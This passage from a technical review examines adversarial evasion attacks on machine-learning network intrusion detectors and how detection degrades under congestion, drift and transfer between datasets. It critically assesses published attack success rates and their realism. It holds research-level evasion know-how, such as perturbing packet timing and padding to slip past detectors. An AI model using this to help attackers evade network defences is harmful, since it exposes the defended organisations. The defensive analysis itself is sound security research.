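Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras published the first version of their attack and defence framework, TIKI-TAKA, in 2020. They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), and a hybrid of convolutional and LSTM layers. On clean traffic, each reached an F1 of about 0.96 at separating attacks from benign flows.

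They then used 50,000 malicious flows to attack the detectors with five black-box methods designed for images, including HopSkipJump. The methods could change only 22 features, mostly the gaps between packets and the lengths of active and idle periods, and could change each by at most 20% of its original value. They also checked some relations between features, for example that a mean plus or minus one standard deviation stayed between the minimum and the maximum.

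The best attack success rate was 35.7%. HopSkipJump averaged 30.5% across the three detectors but needed about 54,000 queries for each success. Pointwise, a simpler method that adds noise and then restores features one at a time, reached 30.9% with about 360 queries. Even 360 trial connections for each disguised flow could attract attention, and the attacker would also need to know clearly whether the detector had flagged each one.

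Success varied widely with the type of attack and the model. These are HopSkipJump's results.

| Attack being disguised | MLP | CNN | CNN with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 40.3% | 0.7% | 41.0% |
| Denial of service, SlowHTTPTest | 99.0% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| Denial of service, Hulk | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FTP password guessing | 68.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.0% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
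| Infiltration | 56.0% | 55.6% | 56.0% |

The infiltration figures need particular care because the detectors already tend to miss these flows, so an attacker barely has to disguise them. When the same types of network had to name each attack, they labelled more than 90% of clean infiltration flows benign.

Perturbations also transferred between the detectors, but unevenly. In the two-class task, 70% of those that fooled the CNN also fooled the MLP, while only 22% of those that fooled the MLP also fooled the CNN. A later section on ensembles covers a broader comparison of eight attacks.

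### Network depth in traffic and in images

More recent studies have examined which properties of a detector make it easier to fool. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained five fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers on 78 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained five matching networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and attacked all ten with FGSM.

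| Hidden layers | Attack recall, clean | Attack recall, ε = 0.06 | Attack recall, ε = 0.1 | Digit accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.533 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.451 |

The extra layers did not improve performance on clean traffic. At ε = 0.1, the one-layer network still detected 70% of attacks, while the five-layer network detected none. The five-layer network still had 80% accuracy because about four-fifths of the test flows were benign. Among the digit networks, by contrast, the deeper ones did slightly better than the one-layer network.

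elShehaby and Matrawy explain the contrast by the size of the input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even a shallow network gives an attacker many small changes to add up, as in the linear example. With only 78 traffic features, a shallow network has less room to fail, and extra layers make it more sensitive.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth, because the four- and five-layer networks also had a layer of 512 units, while the one-layer network had only 64 units. It also tested only FGSM, and PGD might have exposed weaknesses in the shallow networks too. Still, the result is a reason to try a small network first, since on this dataset it performed no worse than the larger ones on clean traffic.

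### Robustness by attack category

Raj and colleagues grouped the 12 classes of the ACI-IoT-2023 dataset into benign traffic and four attack categories. They report that perturbations cut the F1 score for reconnaissance (scans and ping sweeps) by up to 78%, compared with 0.04% for password guessing.

These figures measure classification errors rather than evasion. The detectors had to name the class of each flow, so a port scan mislabelled as another kind of scan counted as an error, although it would still raise an alert. Raj and colleagues also perturbed the benign flows, and the two neural networks' F1 on benign traffic fell to around 0.2 under FGSM at ε = 0.1. An attacker gains nothing from altering other people's benign traffic unless they want to flood analysts with false alarms.

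The study attributes the gap between categories to differences in "CLEVER scores". CLEVER is an established estimate of how far an input must move before its label changes, but the study's version averages the distances between flows of the same class. This average does not show how close the flows are to the decision boundary, so it does not explain the gap, though the gap may be real.

The TIKI-TAKA results also suggest that password guessing is not always hard to disguise. HopSkipJump hid 47% of SSH guessing flows from the CNN but none from the MLP, and the pattern was reversed for FTP guessing. How easily an attack can be hidden seems to depend as much on the model as on the attack category.

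### One change for every flow

The methods described so far compute a separate change for each flow. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed once, that the attacker adds to every flow. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one against detectors trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for correct labels. Once trained, such a detector is an ordinary neural network that picks the label with the higher predicted reward, so a white-box attacker can use its gradient.

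For each flow in a sample of about 600, the method runs several PGD attacks and measures how far each attack moves the flow past the decision boundary. It then adjusts the shared change in the direction that would further increase the largest distance. The idea is that a change that carries one flow well past the boundary will probably carry similar flows across too.

The main target was a network with four hidden layers, trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The budget ε limited the length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), not the change to each feature. The detector missed about 20% of attack flows at ε = 0.04 and 72% at ε = 0.09. An older universal method also reached 72% at ε = 0.09, so the new method did better mainly at other budgets. A variant that focused the change on the three most influential features worked best overall.

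These budgets are not comparable with those in the depth study. The features have a different scale, and a total length of 0.09 spread evenly over nine features would move each one by only 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to keep the altered records consistent. The attack directly changes five features (packets and bytes in each direction, and duration), recalculates eight others from them, such as packets per second and average packet size, and leaves the rest unchanged. An earlier study from the same group, *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), introduced this approach because previous universal attacks on intrusion detectors had ignored the exact arithmetic relationships between features.

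The repair is only partial because the mean gap between packets, which also depends on the duration and the packet count, is not recalculated. In the experiment, the attacker can also set how many packets and bytes the victim sends back, which a real attacker could influence at most indirectly. The 72% result therefore shows that the model is sensitive to a consistent shift in a few features, but not that an attacker could produce that shift in real traffic.

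### Flow records that no traffic could produce

An unconstrained attack can break the arithmetic links between a flow record's columns. In the earlier SSH flow, it could raise the forward byte total and lower the mean packet size while leaving the packet count at 12. It could also produce 12.4 packets or a minimum gap longer than the average gap. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) notes that pixels in an image can change independently. Attacks designed for images therefore do not inherently preserve such relations.

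Categorical features cause similar problems. Researchers usually encode a protocol as several columns, with a 1 for the protocol in use and 0 for the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat a record as invalid unless exactly one of these columns is 1 and the rest are 0. Their testing tool, AURORA, can round whole-number features and force a single category. When it scores a model, it gives less weight to altered records that are implausibly far from the originals. These checks remove fractional values such as 12.4 packets, but they do not make the total, count and mean agree.

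Few studies enforce such links. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, checked studies for three kinds of constraint: which features can change, which values each can take, and how features relate to one another. Constraints on how features relate were the least common, appearing in 28 studies, and only 13 studies addressed all three kinds. In Zaro's experiment, most perturbed flows broke at least one arithmetic identity, as a later section describes.

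The network also limits what an attacker can do. Tafreshian and Zhang (2024), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that attackers don't fully control timing because packets cross shared infrastructure. With TCP, both sides must also maintain the connection, so a change that breaks the exchange may end it or draw attention.

An attacker has little control over the victim's replies. Li sorted the features of five datasets into those an attacker at the source can set directly, those the attacker can influence through sustained behaviour, and those the attacker cannot control.

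| Dataset | Features used | Set directly | Influenced | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

In the two largest feature sets, the attacker directly sets only about a third of the columns. Li's attacks change these columns and leave the others fixed. This rules out edits to the victim's replies but can still make related values inconsistent, because packet counts may change while the packet rate stays the same. Li acknowledges that the attacks do not ensure that whole-number features stay whole, that related features stay consistent, or that the original attack still works.

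Researchers differ on which traffic features an attack may change. Tafreshian and Zhang let their attack alter the number of bytes the victim returns, within a range tied to the bytes sent. Some flexibility is reasonable because an attacker can influence replies by sending different requests, but the attacker cannot choose the exact number.

Finally, altered traffic that fools the detector must still work as an attack. A flood that slows down enough to look benign may no longer overwhelm the server, whereas password guessing can still work at a slower rate but takes longer. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) therefore requires a perturbation to be both valid for the network and coherent with the type of attack.

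### Changing packets instead of records

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack edits the model's numerical inputs directly. A problem-space attack edits the real object, which for a NIDS means the packets, and the feature extractor then computes the inputs from them as usual.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese et al., 2021) uses flow duration to show the difference between feature-space and problem-space attacks. In feature space, the attacker increases the duration value directly. In problem space, the attacker has to make the malware wait longer between packets, which lengthens the flow. To edit the value directly on a real network, the attacker would need control of the component that turns traffic into features.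 Someone with that much access to the detector may have easier ways to avoid an alert.

If φ is the program that turns traffic z into a flow record x, a problem-space attack applies a change T to the traffic and the detector reads

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects. Padding packets to increase the byte total, for instance, also changes the mean packet size and the byte rate. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for T, which *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises. The attacker must be able to make the change, the traffic must keep its function, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible.

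It is hard to find packets that produce a chosen flow record. A flow exporter discards most of the packet detail, so many packet sequences can give the same record, and some records match no sequence. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that this difficulty usually prevents attackers from applying gradient methods directly. It adds that researchers have not tested whether traffic altered by existing problem-space attacks on these detectors remains malicious.

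### What changes when the constraints hold

Constraints reduce the number of changes an attacker can combine. If the attacker in the linear example could alter only 22 of the 42 features, the score could shift by at most 22 × 0.02 = 0.44. It would stay at 0.16 or higher, and the detector would catch the flow.

Side effects on other features can shrink the shift further or reverse it. Suppose padding moves the byte total by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.02. If it also moves the mean packet size and byte rate by 0.2 each, and their weights make each change raise the score by 0.02, the score rises by 0.02 overall and the flow looks more suspicious.

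The TIKI-TAKA experiments are consistent with feature restrictions greatly reducing attack success, but they do not isolate that effect. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras also ran white-box attacks that kept the 20% limit but could change features beyond the 22. In the two-class task, FGSM succeeded 68.1% of the time on average, and a version with repeated steps succeeded 91.4% of the time. The black-box attacks, which were restricted to the 22 features, never exceeded 35.7%, but those attackers also knew much less about the models. Even the restricted records were not fully realistic, since the 22 features included gaps in the victim's replies and the attacks left total duration and rates unchanged.

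For these reasons, a high success rate in feature space is evidence of a weakness in the model, not of how often attackers would get through. Nassiri et al. (2026) interpret their unconstrained results on CIC-IDS2017 this way in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. The same applies to the depth and category studies, because neither enforced links between features.

elShehaby and Matrawy defend feature-space testing on the grounds that every problem-space attack ends up as a change in the features. That supports a one-way conclusion. If no change within the budget can fool a detector, no realistic change within it can either. But a successful feature-space attack does not show that a realistic one exists, and a failed attempt with FGSM does not show that no harmful change exists.

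The budget also poorly describes what real attackers can do. A small ε keeps changes to an image invisible to people, but people don't inspect flow records that way. A password guesser who waits ten times longer between packets may move several features well beyond ε = 0.1 while the attack still works. A detector can therefore pass a test at a small budget and still miss a slower version of the same attack.

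Attackers can still evade detection by making practical changes to their traffic. Li cites work by Han and colleagues that evaded machine-learning traffic classifiers this way. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) lists adding delays and padding packet contents as changes an outside attacker can make. To measure how well such changes work, researchers would have to send the altered packets, extract the features again, and check the detector's response and whether the attack still succeeds.

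## How network conditions and new environments degrade detection

Environmental perturbations, such as congestion or a move to another network, affect a detector through the flow features they alter.

### How faults reach the flow record

The SSH connection from the first section carried 12 packets forward and 10 back in two seconds. If the network drops one 150-byte forward packet and the sender waits 0.4 seconds before resending it, the effect on the record depends on where the packet was lost.

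If the packet is lost after passing the sensor, the sensor sees both copies. The exporter records 13 forward packets, 1,950 forward bytes and a duration of 2.4 seconds. The packet rate falls from 11 to 9.6 per second, and the byte rate from 2,200 to about 1,900. If the packet is lost before reaching the sensor, the sensor sees only the second copy. The packet and byte totals stay the same, but the pause still lowers both rates and lengthens the longest gap between packets.

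An overloaded sensor can also miss packets that reach their destination. The recorded counts then fall while the duration barely changes. Missing the first packet of a connection can distort the features more, because CICFlowMeter labels the direction of the first packet it records as "forward". If that packet is the server's reply, the forward and backward columns swap.

| Condition | Mainly changes | Mostly leaves alone |
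|---|---|---|
| Loss and retransmission | Duration, rates, longest gap, sometimes counts | Typical packet size |
| Reordering | Packet order, gaps between packets | Counts, byte totals, duration |
| Fragmentation | Packet counts, packet sizes | Duration |
| Added delay | Duration, gaps, rates | Counts, packet sizes |
| Packets missed by the sensor | Counts, byte totals, rates | Duration |

Packet reordering most affects models that process packets in sequence, such as recurrent networks, because it changes their input. A multilayer perceptron that uses only totals may receive almost the same input as before.

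Fragmentation happens when a packet is too large for a link. Ethernet normally carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes, so a UDP message of 3,000 bytes travels as three fragments. Only the first contains the port numbers, so an exporter that does not reassemble the message cannot match the others to their flow.

Delay lengthens any exchange in which one side waits for the other. If an SSH login needs eight round trips, an extra 50 milliseconds on each adds 0.4 seconds, as much as the lost packet did. An attacker who deliberately waits 0.4 seconds produces much the same duration and rates, so a detector cannot distinguish congestion from evasion using these features alone.

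Flow records also vary with the export software and the network's configuration. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that one exporter may record duration in seconds and another in milliseconds. Two networks can also run SSH on different ports, such as 22 and 4022, so the same file download produces a different record in each. In the paper's collection, UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million flows in its original form and 1.6 million in a NetFlow version made with another exporter.

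### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

All these changes make the traffic a detector later receives differ from its training data. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of change. In what follows, x is the flow record and y is its true label, benign or attack.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the frequency of each kind of record, while P(y | x), the chance that a given record is an attack, stays the same. For example, a company might start backing up its laptops to a cloud service every evening, which makes long uploads common. These uploads are still benign, but the detector may score them inaccurately because they were rare in its training data.

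Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, an administrator's script might log in to twenty servers over SSH every few minutes, so that short, repetitive SSH flows are nearly always benign. After the company retires the script, a flow with the same record is much more likely to be password guessing, but the old detector still labels it benign. Many papers use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change over time.

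Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of attacks in the traffic, while the flows within each class look the same. For example, an attacker might step up a password-guessing campaign until malicious flows rise from 0.01% of traffic to 5%. If a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, both stay the same, but its precision rises from about 1% to 84% and its F1 also rises, although the detector is no better.

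These changes usually occur together, and they are extreme between public datasets. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used NetFlow versions of four datasets in which attacks made up 4%, 12%, 64% and 99.6% of the flows. Comparing F1 scores across these datasets therefore means little.

Operators can tell from unlabelled traffic that the mix of records has changed. If the records look the same but their correct labels have changed, operators can't tell until someone labels new flows.

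### A fixed threshold on moving scores

If a detector's scores for benign flows follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), an operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate sets the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of the distribution lies above that point.

A change in the network then raises every benign score by one standard deviation. The threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 9.2% of benign flows exceed it. False alerts on the first section's example network, which carries a million flows a day, rise from about 10,000 a day to about 92,000, or 64 a minute.

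The operator can restore the 1% false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to 3.33, but the detector then misses more attacks. If attack scores have a mean of 4 and the same spread, recall falls from 95% to 75%.

Scores can also drift downwards. If benign and attack scores both fall by 1 and the threshold stays at 2.33, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04%, which looks like an improvement, but recall again falls to 75%. The AUROC stays at 0.998 because the detector still ranks the flows in the same order.

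*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* found a severe downward drift in CIC-IDS2017. It trained a gradient-boosting model on 150,000 flows from Monday to Thursday, then ran the frozen model on all 703,000 Friday flows in time order. The model caught 8.1% of the attacks with almost no false alarms, although its AUROC was 0.858. During one burst, when attacks made up 46% to 99% of the flows, it caught at most 0.5% of the attacks.

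A different threshold, also chosen from the training days, did not help because most attack scores had fallen below both. Friday's attacks were also largely new to the model, so the result reflects both a change of day and a change of attacks.

### Noise on every feature

The same study tested the effect of measurement error by adding random noise to the input features of models trained on clean data. The noise had a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 25% of each feature's standard deviation in the training data. The models used 7 to 12 features, mostly measures of how varied or lopsided a flow's packets are. They were built with gradient boosting, so the results do not directly concern neural networks.

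| Dataset | Measure | No noise | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Weighted F1 | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| | Recall | 97.7% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Weighted F1 | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.826 | 0.786 |
| | Recall | 98.6% | 52.1% | 44.3% | 36.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Weighted F1 | 0.719 | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| | Recall | 38.2% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Weighted F1 | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
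| | Recall | 98.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% | 79.0% |

On CIC-IDS2017, 5% noise nearly halved recall, but weighted F1 fell only from 0.965 to 0.855, because four-fifths of the sample is benign.

The rise in recall in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 row, from 23.4% to 31.2% as the noise grows, is also misleading. AUROC falls to 0.497 at the same time, so the model separates attacks from benign flows no better than chance.

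Random changes mostly cancelled out in the earlier linear example, but they need not do so in a tree ensemble, which splits on thresholds. On the two CIC datasets, the models seem to have relied on differences so small that even the lowest noise level obscured them.

Independent noise only roughly imitates a faulty network, because a retransmission changes duration, rates and gaps together and leaves other features unchanged. The test measures how sensitive a model is to imprecise values, but real congestion could degrade detection more or less than the noise does.

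### Moving a detector to another network

A new network can differ in its devices, services and attacks, and in how the sensor measures them. Campos's transfer tests between the two CIC datasets showed large drops in performance for tree ensembles, and other researchers have run similar tests with neural networks.

Layeghy and Portmann trained four supervised models on each of their four datasets and tested them on the other three. The models were a feed-forward neural network with five hidden layers of ten units, an LSTM of the same size, a random forest, and an extra-trees classifier, which is similar to a random forest but chooses splits more randomly. They reduced all labels to benign or attack and used default settings to avoid tuning a model to the dataset it was trained on.

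Across the four models, F1 fell by an average of 56.28 points outside their training dataset. The feed-forward network lost 45.84 points, the extra-trees classifier 52.57, the LSTM 54.13 and the random forest 72.56. Layeghy and Portmann conclude that the deep models transfer better on average, but the feed-forward network's smaller loss is partly because it scored only 46.3% when trained and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which limited how far it could fall.

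Some of the transfers look less successful once we account for p, the share of flows that are attacks. A detector that raises an alert on every flow has a recall of 100% and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The next table compares this trivial score with the best transferred result from any of the three training datasets.

| Tested on | Attack share | F1 of always alerting | Best neural F1 | Best tree F1 |
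|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.6% | 99.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| ToN-IoT | 64.0% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 12.0% | 21.3% | 57.6% | 44.8% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

The extra-trees classifier trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 94.8% on BoT-IoT, which is worse than labeling all traffic as an attack would score. The clearest partial success is the feed-forward network trained on ToN-IoT, which reached 57.6% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The same design scored only 46.3% when trained and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so that training may have gone badly. Every model trained on another dataset was close to useless on UNSW-NB15.

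Layeghy and Portmann also stress that transfer between datasets is asymmetric. The extra-trees classifier scored 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% in the reverse direction. Much of this gap would appear with any detector that alerts on nearly everything, since such a detector scores 99.8% on BoT-IoT and 7.7% on UNSW-NB15.

The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to find out what the models relied on. In several cases, almost the whole contribution came from the maximum time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one as a packet passes. Its starting value depends on the sender's operating system, so it reflects the machines and the route more than the attack, and there is no reason to expect a rule based on it to hold on another network. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy* found that the source's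 time-to-live alone separates attacks from benign flows in UNSW-NB15 with an AUROC of 0.989.

Layeghy and Portmann's anomaly detectors, trained only on benign traffic, lost 28.33 points on average, about half as much. But they started from lower scores, mostly between 55% and 88%, and the tests used rebalanced data on which a detector that always alerts would score 67%. The smaller loss is therefore weak evidence that anomaly detection transfers better.

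### Keeping the benign traffic at home

XeNIDS, a framework by Apruzzese and colleagues, trains a separate random forest for each attack in a network's own dataset, then tests this ensemble on attacks recorded on other networks. The benign flows in both training and testing come from the original network. The experiment therefore isolates how well knowledge of attacks transfers, but it does not measure the false alarms that unfamiliar benign traffic would cause.

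Most detectors had an F1 above 90% on attacks from their own network. Results were uneven when the test also included attacks from other networks. Detectors trained on CTU-13, a dataset that contains only botnet attacks, scored 38.1% on denial of service. Those trained on the NetFlow version of ToN-IoT scored 82.1% on botnet attacks, although their training data contained none.

Detectors trained on a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks scored 99.5% on all denial-of-service attacks, but 18 of the 24 attack types came from that same dataset, so the score partly reflects performance on familiar data.

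The way Apruzzese and colleagues chose the detector also favoured good results. For each unfamiliar attack, they used some labelled samples to find the forest in the ensemble that recognised it best, and reported that forest's result. An operator facing an unknown attack has no labelled samples with which to make that choice.

Another experiment showed the danger of mixing datasets. Almost every F1 score was above 99% when the forests were trained and tested on attacks from other networks and benign traffic from the home network. Apruzzese and colleagues were suspicious of these scores, since a model can reach them by recognising which network a flow came from. They could not rule this out because the most important features differed between forests trained on the same botnet with benign traffic from different networks. They recommend that a network's owner run the attack on that network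 and check whether the detector catches it.

### Newer tests, including industrial networks

Detectors with near-perfect accuracy on the dataset they were trained on can still fail on another. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest on UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Its accuracy was 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on ToN-IoT when it was trained on the same dataset, but 39.5% and 38.1% when it was trained on the other one. The published figures imply that, after training on ToN-IoT, it flagged about 84% of benign flows in UNSW-NB15 and only 53% of attacks, so a flagged flow was less likely than average to be an attack.

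Logistic regression's 77.8% accuracy when transferred to ToN-IoT is misleading, because the model labelled almost every flow an attack and about 78% of the test flows were attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested no neural models. They also used only seven shared features for the transfers but the full feature sets for tests within a single dataset, so the missing features may explain part of the drop in performance.

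In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested neural networks small enough to run on industrial devices. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and an LSTM, along with a decision tree, on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from a test network of industrial and consumer devices. They then tested the models on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

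The three datasets share few features, so the models received only 16 yes-or-no inputs, which encode the category of the source and destination ports, the protocol, and four TCP flags. All four models reached an F1 of about 0.97 when tested on data from the same dataset they were trained on. The results below use each target dataset's natural share of attacks, and the false-positive rates were calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

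| Model | Gotham recall | Gotham FPR | Gotham F1 | WUSTL recall | WUSTL FPR | WUSTL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.7% | about 56% | 0.180 | 97.6% | about 99% | 0.134 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 58.2% | about 36% | 0.253 | 74.3% | about 99% | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 45.5% | about 39% | 0.192 | 72.6% | about 98% | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 61.2% | about 34% | 0.275 | 66.5% | about 99% | 0.093 |

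On Gotham, the LSTM could still tell attacks from benign flows to some extent, but it flagged a third of the benign flows, too many for any operator to use it. On WUSTL, the neural networks flagged nearly all benign flows and still missed at least a quarter of the attacks, which is worse than alerting on everything.

Hakim and colleagues grouped port numbers into broad categories to stop the models from memorising individual ports, but the models used the categories as a shortcut instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records in the dataset used for training, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

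Differences in measurement probably also contributed. Edge-IIoTset and Gotham describe single packets, while WUSTL describes whole flows and has no TCP flags. Hakim and colleagues filled in the missing flags with zeros, so the models received a combination of inputs that may have been unusual in training.

They also report that Gotham looks harder than WUSTL on "balanced" samples and easier on natural ones. The published scores imply that the balanced samples contained about 10% attacks for Gotham and 37% for WUSTL. A detector that always alerts would score 0.19 on the Gotham samples and 0.54 on the WUSTL samples, so the reversal reflects the share of attacks and is little evidence of which network is harder.

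Some labelled data from the new network helped, but unpredictably. The LSTM's F1 rose to 0.585 with 2,961 labelled Gotham samples, but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree, retrained on its original data plus the new samples, improved only with the larger sample, from 0.170 to 0.638. The multilayer perceptron improved little, and the convolutional network did not improve.

Hakim and colleagues attacked the same models with HopSkipJump, the query-based method from the previous section. The LSTM and the multilayer perceptron, which had performed best on Gotham, lost 88 points of accuracy, while the convolutional network and the decision tree lost about 45. The exact figures are uncertain because the attack test used only 100 samples and a single run. Even so, the results suggest that resistance to environmental change is not good evidence of resistance to attack, or the reverse.

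### IDSMorph and its separate boundary for each service

Most of these detectors keep a fixed definition of normal traffic when they are moved to a new network. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns what is normal after it is deployed. The system is based on the observation that visits to the same service produce similar traffic. Across ten Google searches, packet contents correlated at about 0.6 between visits, and packet sizes at about 0.99.

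The system first trains a convolutional encoder on one day of unlabelled traffic from an internet backbone. The encoder turns the sizes, gaps and directions of a flow's packets into a short list of numbers called an embedding. It also receives copies of each flow with some packets hidden, shuffled, deleted or duplicated, and learns to give the copies nearly the same embedding as the original. Other training objectives keep the embeddings of different flows apart. A second network adds information about which clients contact which services.

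Both networks stay fixed once the system is in use. IDSMorph groups flows with similar access patterns and treats each group as one service. Within each group, it finds the largest cluster of similar embeddings and takes the cluster's centre as normal for that service. It raises an alert when a flow's embedding is too far from that centre.

The system also builds centres for similar services on different servers, for clients of one service, and for each client's behaviour across all services. It raises an alert when traffic exceeds any of these boundaries, so it may still detect an attacker who imitates normal packets but contacts unusual services.

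The centres move as the traffic changes. IDSMorph compares each new centre with recent ones, and using eight past centres worked best. If the history shows a lasting change, the system adopts the new centre. If the centres only fluctuate around a stable level, it smooths out the disturbance with a forecast from past values.

Fu and colleagues compared IDSMorph with 16 other detectors on 14 public datasets. The others include the transformer ET-BERT, the autoencoder ensemble Kitsune, and several systems based on random forests or simpler statistics. The table shows the loss in F1 on a 100-point scale.

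| Change | Loss for the other detectors | Loss for IDSMorph |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to another dataset | 55.43 on average | at most 1 |
| Moved, with fine-tuning on 5% of the target data | more than 34.31 | at most 1, without fine-tuning |
| Traffic changing over time, with regular fine-tuning | 33.13 overall | at most 1 |
| New server addresses, some traffic removed or altered | more than 34.53 | at most 2 |
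| Fragmentation, congestion and reordering | more than 74.58 | at most 1 |

According to the abstract, IDSMorph's own loss between datasets is even lower, at no more than 0.12 points. The average for the other detectors is close to the 56.28 points that Layeghy and Portmann found with different models. That average combines neural and non-neural systems, but the figure for transmission faults is a minimum for all 16, so it applies to the neural ones too.

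Fu and colleagues measured rival systems against their own, IDSMorph, and the comparison gives IDSMorph several advantages. Its encoder was trained on shuffled, deleted and duplicated packets, which closely resemble the faults in the test. IDSMorph also uses unlabelled traffic from the target network to establish what is normal, while the rivals in the first row get no data from that network. The description of the fault test gives no loss rate or delay, so readers cannot judge whether the conditions were ordinary or extreme.

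IDSMorph's average AUROC is 0.9994, against 0.9356 for the best rival, and it reaches 1.0000 on CIC-IDS2017. Engelen and colleagues found many mislabelled flows in that dataset, so a score this high is hard to explain unless the labels in this experiment were much cleaner.

In ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, IDSMorph's F1 fell by 21.42 points without the moving boundaries, 13.31 without the part that models clients and services, and 6.75 without the flow encoder's consistency training. It fell by 29.85 points when a single boundary for the whole network replaced the many boundaries. IDSMorph's resilience therefore seems to come mostly from relearning what is normal for each service, and less from describing individual flows better.

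*ZT-SDN* (Katsis and Bertino, 2024) also uses separate profiles. It learns how each application normally sends data and uses this to control the application's network access. Katsis and Bertino report that it tolerates delay, jitter and reduced bandwidth reasonably well. Mateen, an adaptive ensemble described in a later section, updates its models instead of using separate profiles.

### A month in a working network

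Fu and colleagues also ran IDSMorph for a month in a research organisation's network, with 352 active client machines and 2.268 billion traffic records. A red team, which attacks a network to test it, chose its own methods and timing without telling the defenders. The attacks included malware that contacted its controller at long intervals, encrypted data theft, password guessing and flooding. They targeted only internal test systems in a separate part of the network.

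IDSMorph caught every recorded attack, with a precision of 0.9999. At most about 11,000 records, less than 0.0005% of the traffic, were malicious. If the precision covers all the records, the system raised only about one false alarm in the month. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised more than 22 million on the same traffic.

When Fu and colleagues injected extra backbone traffic, IDSMorph's F1 stayed above 99%, while the other detectors' F1 fell below 5%. Attacks were so rare in this test that even a fairly good detector would have a very low F1, so the low scores do not necessarily mean that the other detectors missed the attacks.

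The deployment is stronger evidence than another benchmark because the attackers acted independently and the background traffic was real. But it covers one organisation, and privacy and legal restrictions prevent others from checking the data. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that a record of the red team's attacks does not prove that all other traffic was benign. Traffic from an intruder outside the exercise would be labelled normal, so a correct alert on it would count as a false alarm.

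The system's detection performance also depends on the similarity threshold above which it treats flows as related. In one test, F1 was 0.9994 at a threshold of 0.9. It fell to 0.910 at 0.8, where the system merged unrelated services, and to 0.960 at 0.95, where it split related flows. An operator in a new network would have no labelled attacks to use in finding the best threshold.

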